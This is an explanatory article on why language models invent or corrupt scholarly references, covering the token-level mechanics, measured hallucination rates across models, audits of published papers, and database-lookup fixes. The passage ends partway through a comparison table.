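# Why language models invent author names and paper titles, and which training formats teach them new facts

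## How a language model writes a reference

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a scholarly reference on almost any topic in correct bibliographic style, but many of these references describe works that do not exist or give a real work the wrong authors, title or date. A reference is made up of fields: the work's authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference), volume, pages and any identifier, such as the DOI that a publisher registers for an article.

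False references are one form of hallucination, the usual term for a false but plausible statement that a model gives as fact. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong (*Why language models hallucinate*, 2025).

Two bodies of research bear on the problem. The first measures the errors and looks for their causes. The model may never have stored the fact, it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or training may have rewarded guessing. The second studies how to teach a model new facts through further training, and which formats work best. Combining the two raises the practical question of whether better-formatted training could make a model recall references correctly.

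### How models learn and produce text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare surname may be split into several. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and then the model computes again. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but they produce it the same way.

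The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. No factor represents whether the cited work exists.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, lists the usual sources of that text as web pages, books, academic publications, technical blogs and online discussions. None of it is labeled true or false. As OpenAI explains, spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, whereas no pattern predicts a pet's birthday.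 The layout of a reference follows consistent patterns too, but its first page number, like the birthday, can't be predicted from them.

A pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

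Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it in post-training, and others use it to adapt a finished model to their own material. It can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are long and thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many.

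### Memory and search

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. In a closed-book test, the model has no search tool or supplied documents, so it must rely on parametric memory alone. The weights contain no list of references that a user could read. When the model gives a correct author list, it is because training made those names the likely continuation.

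When a model uses a search tool, the text of a retrieved page is added to the text the model is continuing. The model can then copy the correct names and numbers from the page, but it can also fail to, so a reference written after a search is not necessarily copied. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested three models with web search and could not determine whether a given field came from a retrieved page or from memory, because the companies' interfaces do not show this.

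### One invented reference, step by step

Niimi opens with a reference to a paper that does not exist. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, produced it when asked for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, which marketers use to sort customers by the recency, frequency and monetary value of their purchases. The request also specified the reference format (author, year, title, journal, volume, number, pages), and GPT-4.1 filled in every field.

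Several parts of the reference are real, including the journal. Niimi traces the first two surnames to Chitturi, Raghunathan and Mahajan's *Form versus function* (2007), a study of emotions and product preferences unrelated to RFM. The reference's title begins like Fader, Hardie and Lee's *RFM and CLV* (2005), where CLV stands for customer lifetime value.

| Field | GPT-4.1's output | Nearest real text |
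|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., & Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi, Rajagopal Raghunathan, Vijay Mahajan |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice |
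| Year, volume, issue | 2010, 12(1) | Volume 12 ran from July 2010 to April 2011 |
| Pages | 1–10 | None |

Niimi prints the output but not the probabilities behind it, so any account of the individual steps is a reconstruction. The requested style starts with an author, and a surname from marketing research is a reasonable first choice. After "Chitturi", the name "Raghunathan" is likely, because the two appear together wherever anyone cites the 2007 article. The initials have much weaker support, and GPT-4.1 gave P. and B. although both authors have the initial R. The article's third author is Mahajan, but GPT-4.1 listed Sciandra and Sikora instead, and Niimi offers no source for either name.

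The year is a little odd, since the user wanted recent papers and GPT-4.1's knowledge runs to June 2024. The title matches the real one for its first four words, up to and including "Using". The real title continues with "Iso-Value Curves", the name Fader and colleagues give to a device for grouping customers who have different purchase histories but similar future value. That phrase is rare, and a model needs to have learned this particular title to produce it. The model instead wrote "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which is probable because it is ordinary enough to end any number of business titles.

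Both of the real articles appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. If GPT-4.1 had only mixed their two records, it would probably have named that journal. Instead it named the *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice*, which suits the invented subtitle better, and added an extra comma to the name. The publisher's volume list shows that volume 12 of that journal began in July 2010, so the year, volume and issue agree with one another. The model may have stored the link between year and volume, or it may have been lucky; we can't tell from the output alone. The page range, 1–10, is also normal for the first article in an issue.

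Each step was reasonable given the steps before it. But all the fields of a true reference must also belong to the same work, and the product of next-token probabilities ensures this only as far as the training text has linked those fields. Small chances of error also add up across fields. If each of seven fields independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole record would be right only 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real fields are not independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that errors in author, year and venue tend to occur together, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how quickly a record can go wrong.

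### Kinds of error

A fabricated reference, such as the RFM reference, matches no existing work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One lists an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal, which never published it.

Under this definition, a reference is fabricated if the work it cites does not exist, no matter who or what made it up. Ansari found one fabricated reference, to a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, that had already appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. Ansari infers that a model learned the false reference in training and then reproduced it. That is possible, but a human author could also have copied it from the preprint.

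A corrupted reference points to a real work but has one or more fields wrong. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the right authors, title, year and venue for a 2012 paper on social circles but listed its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. In a case with more errors, reported by Niimi, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author for a much-cited 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, a method that supplies a model with retrieved documents. But it dated the paper 2023, named the wrong venue, and ended the author list with Riedel, omitting the last author, Kiela.

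A substituted reference describes a different real work from the one the user wanted. Rao and Callison-Burch asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a 2016 paper on where cancer returns after an operation that removes the kidney and ureter. GPT-5 gave another 2016 paper on the same disease by the same first author, Yamashita, from a different journal. The volume, issue and pages fitted that journal. Every field in a substituted reference can be accurate for the work it describes, so a reader who does not know which work the user wanted cannot detect the substitution.

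A writer can also cite a real work, correctly described, for a claim it does not contain. Citing Fader, Hardie and Lee's article as evidence about emotions in product choice would be an example. This problem is separate from invented references and is not the subject here. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, and studies citations that are false regardless of whether the claim they support is true.

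The line between fabricated and corrupted references is less firm than the definitions suggest, because researchers have to decide how much of a real work a reference must match to count as pointing to it. *CiteCheck* (2026) calls an error minor if the intended paper exists and its title is mostly intact, and major if the paper does not exist. Niimi also goes mainly by the title, so the RFM reference counts as wholly hallucinated. Ansari reserves "total fabrication" for references that have no overlap with any real work. Under that rule, the RFM reference would be "partial attribute corruption" because it has borrowed surnames and a real journal.

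*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) instead scores references from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for title similarity, 20 for author overlap and 20 for year agreement. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The false RFM title and the real one share six of fourteen words, which gives about 26 points. The authors and year add none. Naser classes any score below 30 as outright fabrication and 50 to 64 as a "near miss", so the RFM reference counts as a fabrication, about 4 points below the cutoff.

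A looser rule can miss serious errors. In a 2024 study that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated when at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-4.1's version of the retrieval paper would not count as hallucinated, because only its year is wrong among those three. Studies with different rules can therefore report very different rates of hallucination for the same references.

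### Why references are a good test of recall

A reference is easier to mark right or wrong than most of what a model writes. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is fair, but publishers' databases record a correct value for every field of a reference, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, and a DOI either leads to the right paper or does not. In their study, simple matching rules settled 93.6 percent of the fields, and the rest needed a judgment about partial matches. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Agrawal and colleagues used false references as a "model organism" for hallucination, much as biologists use fruit flies to study heredity.

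A reference also tests several kinds of recall at once. A model can partly guess a title from the topic, and a volume number from the year if it has learned when the journal began, but it cannot work out a starting page from the rest of the record. Comparing the fields of one reference gives some idea of where the model stopped recalling and started guessing. Niimi then measured how this varies with a paper's citation count.

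Marking references can also go wrong. The same work may exist as a preprint and as a journal article, with different but valid years and identifiers. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 134 had more than one such version, and the researchers accepted a field if it matched any of them. Databases also have gaps. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that an automatic check had classed as hallucinated, and eight turned out to be real.

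## How often references are invented, in tests and in published papers

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had the chatbot write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. They searched databases and websites for the 636 references in the 84 reviews and found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Both models are now several generations old. The gap between them suggested that better models would fabricate fewer references, which later tests only partly support.

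### Ten models in four fields

Naser compared ten models from six companies on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. For each topic, Naser asked for the most important papers ("seminal" work) and, in a separate request, the main advances of 2020 to 2025 ("recent" work). Naser ran each request three times, instructing the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight. Software looked up every reference in three scholarly databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match on Naser's 100-point scale. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated in the main results and used a threshold of 65 in a second set.

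| Model | References | Below 80 points | Below 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
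| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The results depend heavily on the threshold. Because the title is worth most of the points, a reference with the right title and year passes at 80 even if every author is wrong, while one with the right title, half the authors and the wrong year scores about 70 and fails. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as genuine. Most references that fail at the 80-point threshold are therefore probably corrupted references to real works, so the share of fabricated references is closer to the 17 percent in the last column than to the 42 percent beside it.

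Taken at face value, the table shows that newer models are not always better. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent with GPT-5-mini, but the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8 percent with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent with Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests several possible reasons for the increase, such as different training data or a lack of tests for citation accuracy during development, but cannot tell which apply. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation: Llama 4 Maverick beat Llama 4 Scout by 16 percentage points, and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5-nano by 12. Models with publicly released weights did almost the same as those without. Across fields, rates ranged from 26.6 percent in AI and language processing to 50.1 percent in structural engineering, with biomedicine (39.4 percent) and climate science (41.8 percent) in between.

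Most of the ten models are small or cheap versions. Naser left out models built for long reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3, and the largest systems of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. We can infer little from the results about how those would have done.

The denominators are also a problem. Naser reports that 74.1 percent of references failed when the request was for recent work, and 55.0 percent when it was for seminal work. Any mix of the two should have a failure rate between those figures, but the overall rate is 41.7 percent, and nine of the ten models are below 55 percent.

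The likely explanation is another condition, in which Naser gave the model a list of real papers and asked it to pick the five most relevant. The total of 69,557 covers all the responses, so it appears to include these picks, which the model only had to copy. Naser does not say how many references were copied, but the other counts allow a rough estimate. Each model gave 1,515 responses. With 101 topics and three repetitions, 606 of these were responses to requests for recent or seminal papers, and 303 were responses to questions that did not ask for references. The remaining 606 were responses to the lists, and at five picks each they would contain up to 3,030 copied references per model.

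GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 references. If 3,030 were copies, it recalled about 525 from memory. If all 406 of its failures were among those, its failure rate from memory was about 77 percent. The same calculation gives 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-5-mini no longer shows an improvement. These assumptions can't be exactly right, because they give Haiku 4.5 more failures than recalled references. Still, GPT-5-mini's failure rate from memory is probably far higher than its overall rate of 11.4 percent, and the ranking may partly reflect how many references each model listed.

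The comparison between recent and seminal requests looks more reliable. All ten models did 12 to 24 points worse on recent work. Naser's explanation is that older, famous papers appear in many training documents, while recent ones appear in few or came out after the training data ended.

### Thirteen models and a fixed number of references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 on 40 areas of computer science. Their request was more demanding than Naser's. It named an area and an example paper, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, and forbade apologies and empty answers. Their checking was more lenient in one respect, because they checked only the title. A reference passed if its title was at least 90 percent similar, character by character, to a real work's title.

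In the half of the conditions where models could not search the web, failure rates ranged from 14.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95.3 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was 21.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 42.5 percent for GPT-5 and 59.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not all of these models were small, so the problem in 2025 went well beyond the cheap versions that Naser tested. Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 of the references that the software had rejected, and agreed with it on 392. The other eight included websites and poorly indexed papers.

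The failure rate again rose with the date of the cited work, from 27.6 percent for references dated 2000 to 98.8 percent for those dated 2025. Some models also drew on the prompt for their references. xAI's Grok 4 Fast failed on every reference in artificial intelligence, mostly because it had combined parts of the example papers in the prompt to make new titles.

Two models appear in both studies, and their results give some idea of how much a rate depends on the test. DeepSeek-V3.1 had similar rates in Xu's test (14.7 percent) and under Naser's looser threshold (14.0 percent). Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 11.8 percent under that threshold but 44.2 percent in Xu's test. The studies used different fields, requests and matching rules, and Naser's figures probably include copied references, so there is no way to tell which difference mattered most.

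The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model invents references. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, tried to get ChatGPT 5 to produce a fully fabricated reference and never succeeded, although its references regularly had extra words in titles, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They do not describe these attempts in detail. Xu asked for a fixed number of references, so a model had to continue even after it ran out of real papers it could name, which may explain much of the contrast with GPT-5's 42.5 percent.

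*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on guidelines for orthopedic surgeons, had a similar outcome to Bienz's attempts. Of 2,736 references, 195 (7.1 percent) were fabricated, but fewer than half were correct in all seven fields checked, which included the authors, title and page numbers. The test used the default version of ChatGPT, so it may not have been closed-book. Still, it shows that many references can contain errors even when few are fabricated.

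### An audit of 111 million references

To find out how many false references reach the scientific literature, researchers have to check the papers themselves, because tests only show what models write when asked for references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The rest were a 10 percent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal papers.

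An automatic title search matched 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest pointed to websites and other nonacademic sources, and in other cases the software had extracted the title badly, so a missing match did not necessarily mean that a reference was invented. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove the nonacademic sources and repair the titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. They then found some of the remaining works on Google Scholar.

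Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline to estimate how many of the unmatched references were invented, without judging each one. Papers from those years also contain references that no database can match, because of typing errors, obscure journals and so on, and the share of such references was fairly steady until late 2022. They count only the excess over that earlier level as hallucinated. If, for example, 0.5 percent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.9 percent had none in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4 percent.

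By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 covers only these four collections and assumes that the trend continued after August, when the data end.

This method's weak point is its assumption that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If databases had become slower to list new papers, the unmatched share would have risen without any inventions. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against such explanations. Subfields of arXiv in which abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. This evidence isn't decisive, because fields that use AI heavily may also cite the newest work. But a fault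 in one database would not easily explain a sharp rise in four collections with different subjects and file formats.

Most affected papers have a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 percent unmatched references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. This is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions, most of them real, without checking them all.

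#### Who gets the false credit

An invented reference can still name real people, as the RFM example did with Chitturi and Raghunathan. Zhao and colleagues asked which people benefit. Since they did not know which unmatched references were invented, they gave each one a probability that depended on its month and fitted this equation:

yᵢ = α + γ(field) + δₜ + βpₜ + θqₜ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is a trait of the reference, such as how many papers its authors have published. The terms γ and δ account for differences between fields and months, and ε is the remaining error. An unmatched reference from month t has probability pₜ of being hallucinated and probability qₜ = 1 − pₜ of being an ordinary failure. Both are set to zero for matched references. The coefficient β estimates how hallucinated references differ from real ones in the same field and month.

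The names in hallucinated references were 22.2 percent less likely to belong to any researcher on record. When they did belong to one, that person had on average 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points, a finding that Zhao and colleagues call suggestive. One plausible reason is that a model is more likely to produce names that appear often in its training text, as prominent researchers' names do. The false credit probably adds to an advantage that these researchers already have.

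### One biomedical paper in 277

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead identified individual false references. They scanned almost 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, which links to a record in the main biomedical database. Software compared each of these references with its linked record. A language model screened out mismatches that were only differences of wording, and the software searched four databases for the remaining titles. It labeled a reference fabricated only if none of the databases contained its title.

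This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and found that 91 percent of the software's positive results were correct. They did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

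CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 article on surgical methods for joining the ureters to the bowel, in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. The fabricated references all fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists. Such cases are unusual, since 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

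Topaz and colleagues could not establish who or what had made up the references. The rise fits the spread of chatbots, given the months between submission and publication, but the team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Retraction Watch reported that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, said the team's letter gives too little detail about its methods.

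The two large audits report very different numbers. For August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues skipped the 23 percent of references without a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a false reference could enter their count only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. Zhao's estimate includes everything above the baseline, including any ordinary errors that have become more common. Topaz's count is therefore almost certainly too low, while Zhao's estimate could be too high or too low.

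### Conference papers

Audits of AI and computing conferences are smaller, but people can check the flagged references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three language processing conference series. They found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). Ansari used a list from GPTZero, which sells AI detection software. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 false references in 53 of them. Under Ansari's strict definition, 66 of the 100 had no overlap with any real work, and 27 mixed real and false details.

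Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 papers from four high-performance computing conferences. They found 38 references with false or reworded titles in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025, and none in the papers from 2021. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers included a disclosure of using it for references.

Untraceable references existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues also checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. An average of 0.89 percent of papers had at least one invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, and 1.61 percent did in 2025. The most common case was an ordinary error, in which 16 papers cited AugMix, a real method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title it never had. The researchers traced the false title to the citation button on OpenReview, which hosts the paper. Without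 a baseline from before ChatGPT, some of those 16 papers could easily have looked like evidence of AI use.

### Why the two kinds of rate are so far apart

Rates in tests often exceed 20 percent, while rates in print are mostly below 1 percent of references. These figures don't contradict each other. In a test, a model writes every reference and nobody corrects the output. In print, people still find most references in other ways, and authors, reviewers and editors have a chance to remove the false ones. A simple model of the printed rate is

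r = m × h × s

where m is the share of references that come from a language model, h is the share of those that are invented, and s is the share of the invented ones that survive checking. With m at 4 percent, h at 20 percent and s at 50 percent, r is 0.4 percent, close to Zhao's figure for arXiv. But h at 40 percent and s at 25 percent would give the same result, so nobody can work back from the printed rate to the error rate of the models. The printed rate can also rise while models improve, if more authors use them or check less.

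Moderators and journals seem to catch few of the invented references that authors leave in. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

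The rates also appear to vary more because some are counted per paper and others per reference. Xu's audit found invalid references in 1.07 percent of papers, but only 0.03 percent of all references were invalid, because a paper usually cites dozens of works. "One paper in 277" sounds similar to "0.39 percent of references", but the problem is much more common at the second rate.

Gaps in databases barely change the result of a test but can greatly inflate the result of an audit of published papers. Suppose a checking program fails to find 1 percent of real works. In a test with 10,000 references, 4,000 of them invented, it wrongly rejects 60 real ones, which raises the measured rate from 40 to 40.6 percent. In an audit of 10,000 published references, 30 of them invented, it wrongly rejects about 100, which raises the measured rate from 0.3 to 1.3 percent. False flags are common in real audits.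 Sakai and colleagues had to check 2,950 flagged papers to find their 295. Xu's software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, of which 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other nonacademic sources.

Matching rules affect the results of both kinds of study, as Naser's two thresholds showed for tests. Rules that check only titles, like those of Xu and Zhao, accept a real title with an invented author list. Few audits check for wrong authors. Bienz and colleagues did, and found 46 references in the 2025 papers with more than half of the listed authors wrong, including references to works that do not exist.

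The databases are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has seen only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get an entry once a published paper includes it. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a nonexistent 2024 conference paper attributed to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. At least two papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so their method misses invented references that several papers already cite.

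## What changes when the model can search the web

Most of the error rates so far come from models working from memory, but chatbots now often search the web before they answer. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how accurate references are with web search. They chose 931 papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and sorted them into three groups. The popular papers are the most cited from 2010 to 2022, with median citation counts from 500 in quantum computing to 3,567 in medicine. The little-cited papers date from 2015 to 2025 and are in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference by citations. The recent papers date from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ends.

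GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each received the title and first author of every paper and had to return an entry in BibTeX, a file format for references. This is easier than Naser and Xu's tasks, because the model does not have to think of a paper and the prompt contains part of the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch scored nine fields: entry type (such as journal article), authors, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI. In the authors field, they checked only the first author's surname.

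With search, the models got 83.6 percent of the fields right. Another 10.1 percent were missing, 3.5 percent were partly right, 1.8 percent were fabricated and 1.0 percent belonged to a different work. Missing fields were therefore more than five times as common as fabricated ones. Only 50.9 percent of entries had every field right, although some of the others had trivial faults, such as a difference in title formatting.

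| | Popular | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct fields** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| **Wholly correct entries** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 42.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2% | 49.0% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 49.6% | 39.3% |

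### Memory or poor indexing

Rao and Callison-Burch take the drop in scores from popular to recent papers as a sign that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. They argue that all three groups of papers would have similar scores if search made up for the gaps in memory. GPT-5 chose not to search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and still got 85.1 percent of their fields right from memory.

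A rival explanation is that search tools find too little about new papers. The recent AI papers allow a partial test, because they all came out after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff of October 2024. GPT-5 got 59.7 percent of fields right for the papers from 2025 but only 34.6 percent for those from 2026. A few of the 2025 papers may have circulated as preprints before the cutoff, but otherwise memory can't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to delays in search indexing. The group has only 49 papers, but the other two models' scores also fell from 2025 to 2026.

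Gemini's results suggest the same thing. Its training knowledge ends in January 2025, yet its accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points from popular to recent papers, compared with 35 for GPT-5 and 39 for Claude. Gemini also consulted the fewest pages, a median of 8 per entry versus 50 for GPT-5, so finding the right page seems to matter more than reading many.

Indexing delays don't explain the gap between popular and little-cited papers well, since most of the little-cited ones had been online for years. Memory may explain it, but far more web pages repeat the details of popular papers, so those papers are also easier to look up. Rao and Callison-Burch did not repeat the requests with search turned off, which would help separate the effects of memory and search. Their results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that memory probably helps with famous papers,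 while the very low scores for the newest ones seem to come mainly from search.

### Swapped records and single wrong fields

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of failure. In one, the model gives the record of a different paper, so many fields are wrong at once, as GPT-5 did with Yamashita's. In the other, it has the right paper but gets one or two fields wrong, as Gemini did with the page numbers of the paper on social circles.

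Rao and Callison-Burch infer the first pattern from how errors cluster. When the year was wrong, the DOI was wrong 91 percent of the time, and when the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98 percent of the time. Title errors were more isolated, and only 33 percent of them came with a wrong author. They conclude that a reader can catch a swapped record by checking just the authors, venue and year. In the Yamashita case, only the venue would have revealed the error.

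Complete swaps were rare, however. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 14 met the definition of a swap, which required at least three fields from another work. Another 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and the remaining 463 had three or more errors of other kinds. Swaps are too rare to account for most of the clustering, and the year alone was wrong in more than 300 entries. Missing fields are a more likely cause, since a model that fails to find a record may leave several fields blank at once. In 23 cases, Gemini or Claude returned no usable entry.

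### Fetching the record instead of writing it

Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib to repair the entries. The program fetches a paper's record through the server behind Zotero, a free reference manager. Given an identifier such as a DOI, the server returns the one record that publishers or databases hold for it, and no language model writes any of the fields. Searching by title is less reliable because it can return several candidates.

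In the two-step version, the model first wrote an entry for each paper from its web search, and the program then fetched the paper's database record. The model, now without a search tool, received both and had to replace its own values with the database's wherever the titles matched. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been right became wrong.

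In the one-step version, the model had web search and clibib together. It had to find the paper's DOI or web address, request the record and write the final entry, with at most three rounds of tool use. Google's interface did not allow this combination, so the test covered only GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5's field accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.7 percent, compared with 92.5 percent in the two-step version. Claude's rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, compared with 87.2 percent in the two-step version. The one-step version also introduced errors into 4.8 percent of the fields that had been correct.

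Rao and Callison-Burch's explanation is that searching and revising at the same time overloads the model. But in the two-step version, the program also looked up the paper using the web address or DOI from the researchers' own list, so it usually started from the right work. In the one-step version, the model had to find the paper itself, and if it settled on the wrong one, it would request the wrong record. The corrections fit this second explanation well. Of the values GPT-5 had taken from other works, it fixed 15.1 percent in the one-step version and 57.1 percent in the two-step version. Separating the steps may still help, but this experiment can't show by how much. For a user who knows only a title and an author, 78.3 percent is probably too optimistic.

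The one-step version did better in one respect. Claude filled in 42.6 percent of its missing fields with it, compared with 32.2 percent with the two-step version, perhaps because in one step it could request a record whenever it noticed a gap.

Many of the answers Rao and Callison-Burch scored the entries against came from the same Zotero server, which could exaggerate the improvement. To check, they looked only at the three subjects where they had compared the answers with a second database, and found a slightly larger gain. This check is weaker than it sounds because the second database contained fewer than 9 percent of the quantum computing papers.

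In the one-step version, access to a database helped little with recent papers. Field accuracy for them rose only from 55.8 to 60.4 percent, even though about 85 percent of requests returned a record, close to the 89 percent for popular papers. Some of the records for recent papers may have been for the wrong paper, and the models may not have used others properly.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gives a clearer view of what happens when a model copies a record. Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and compared three arrangements:

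| | Web search only | Database search, model writes the entry | Database search, program exports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Incomplete author list | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong values | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

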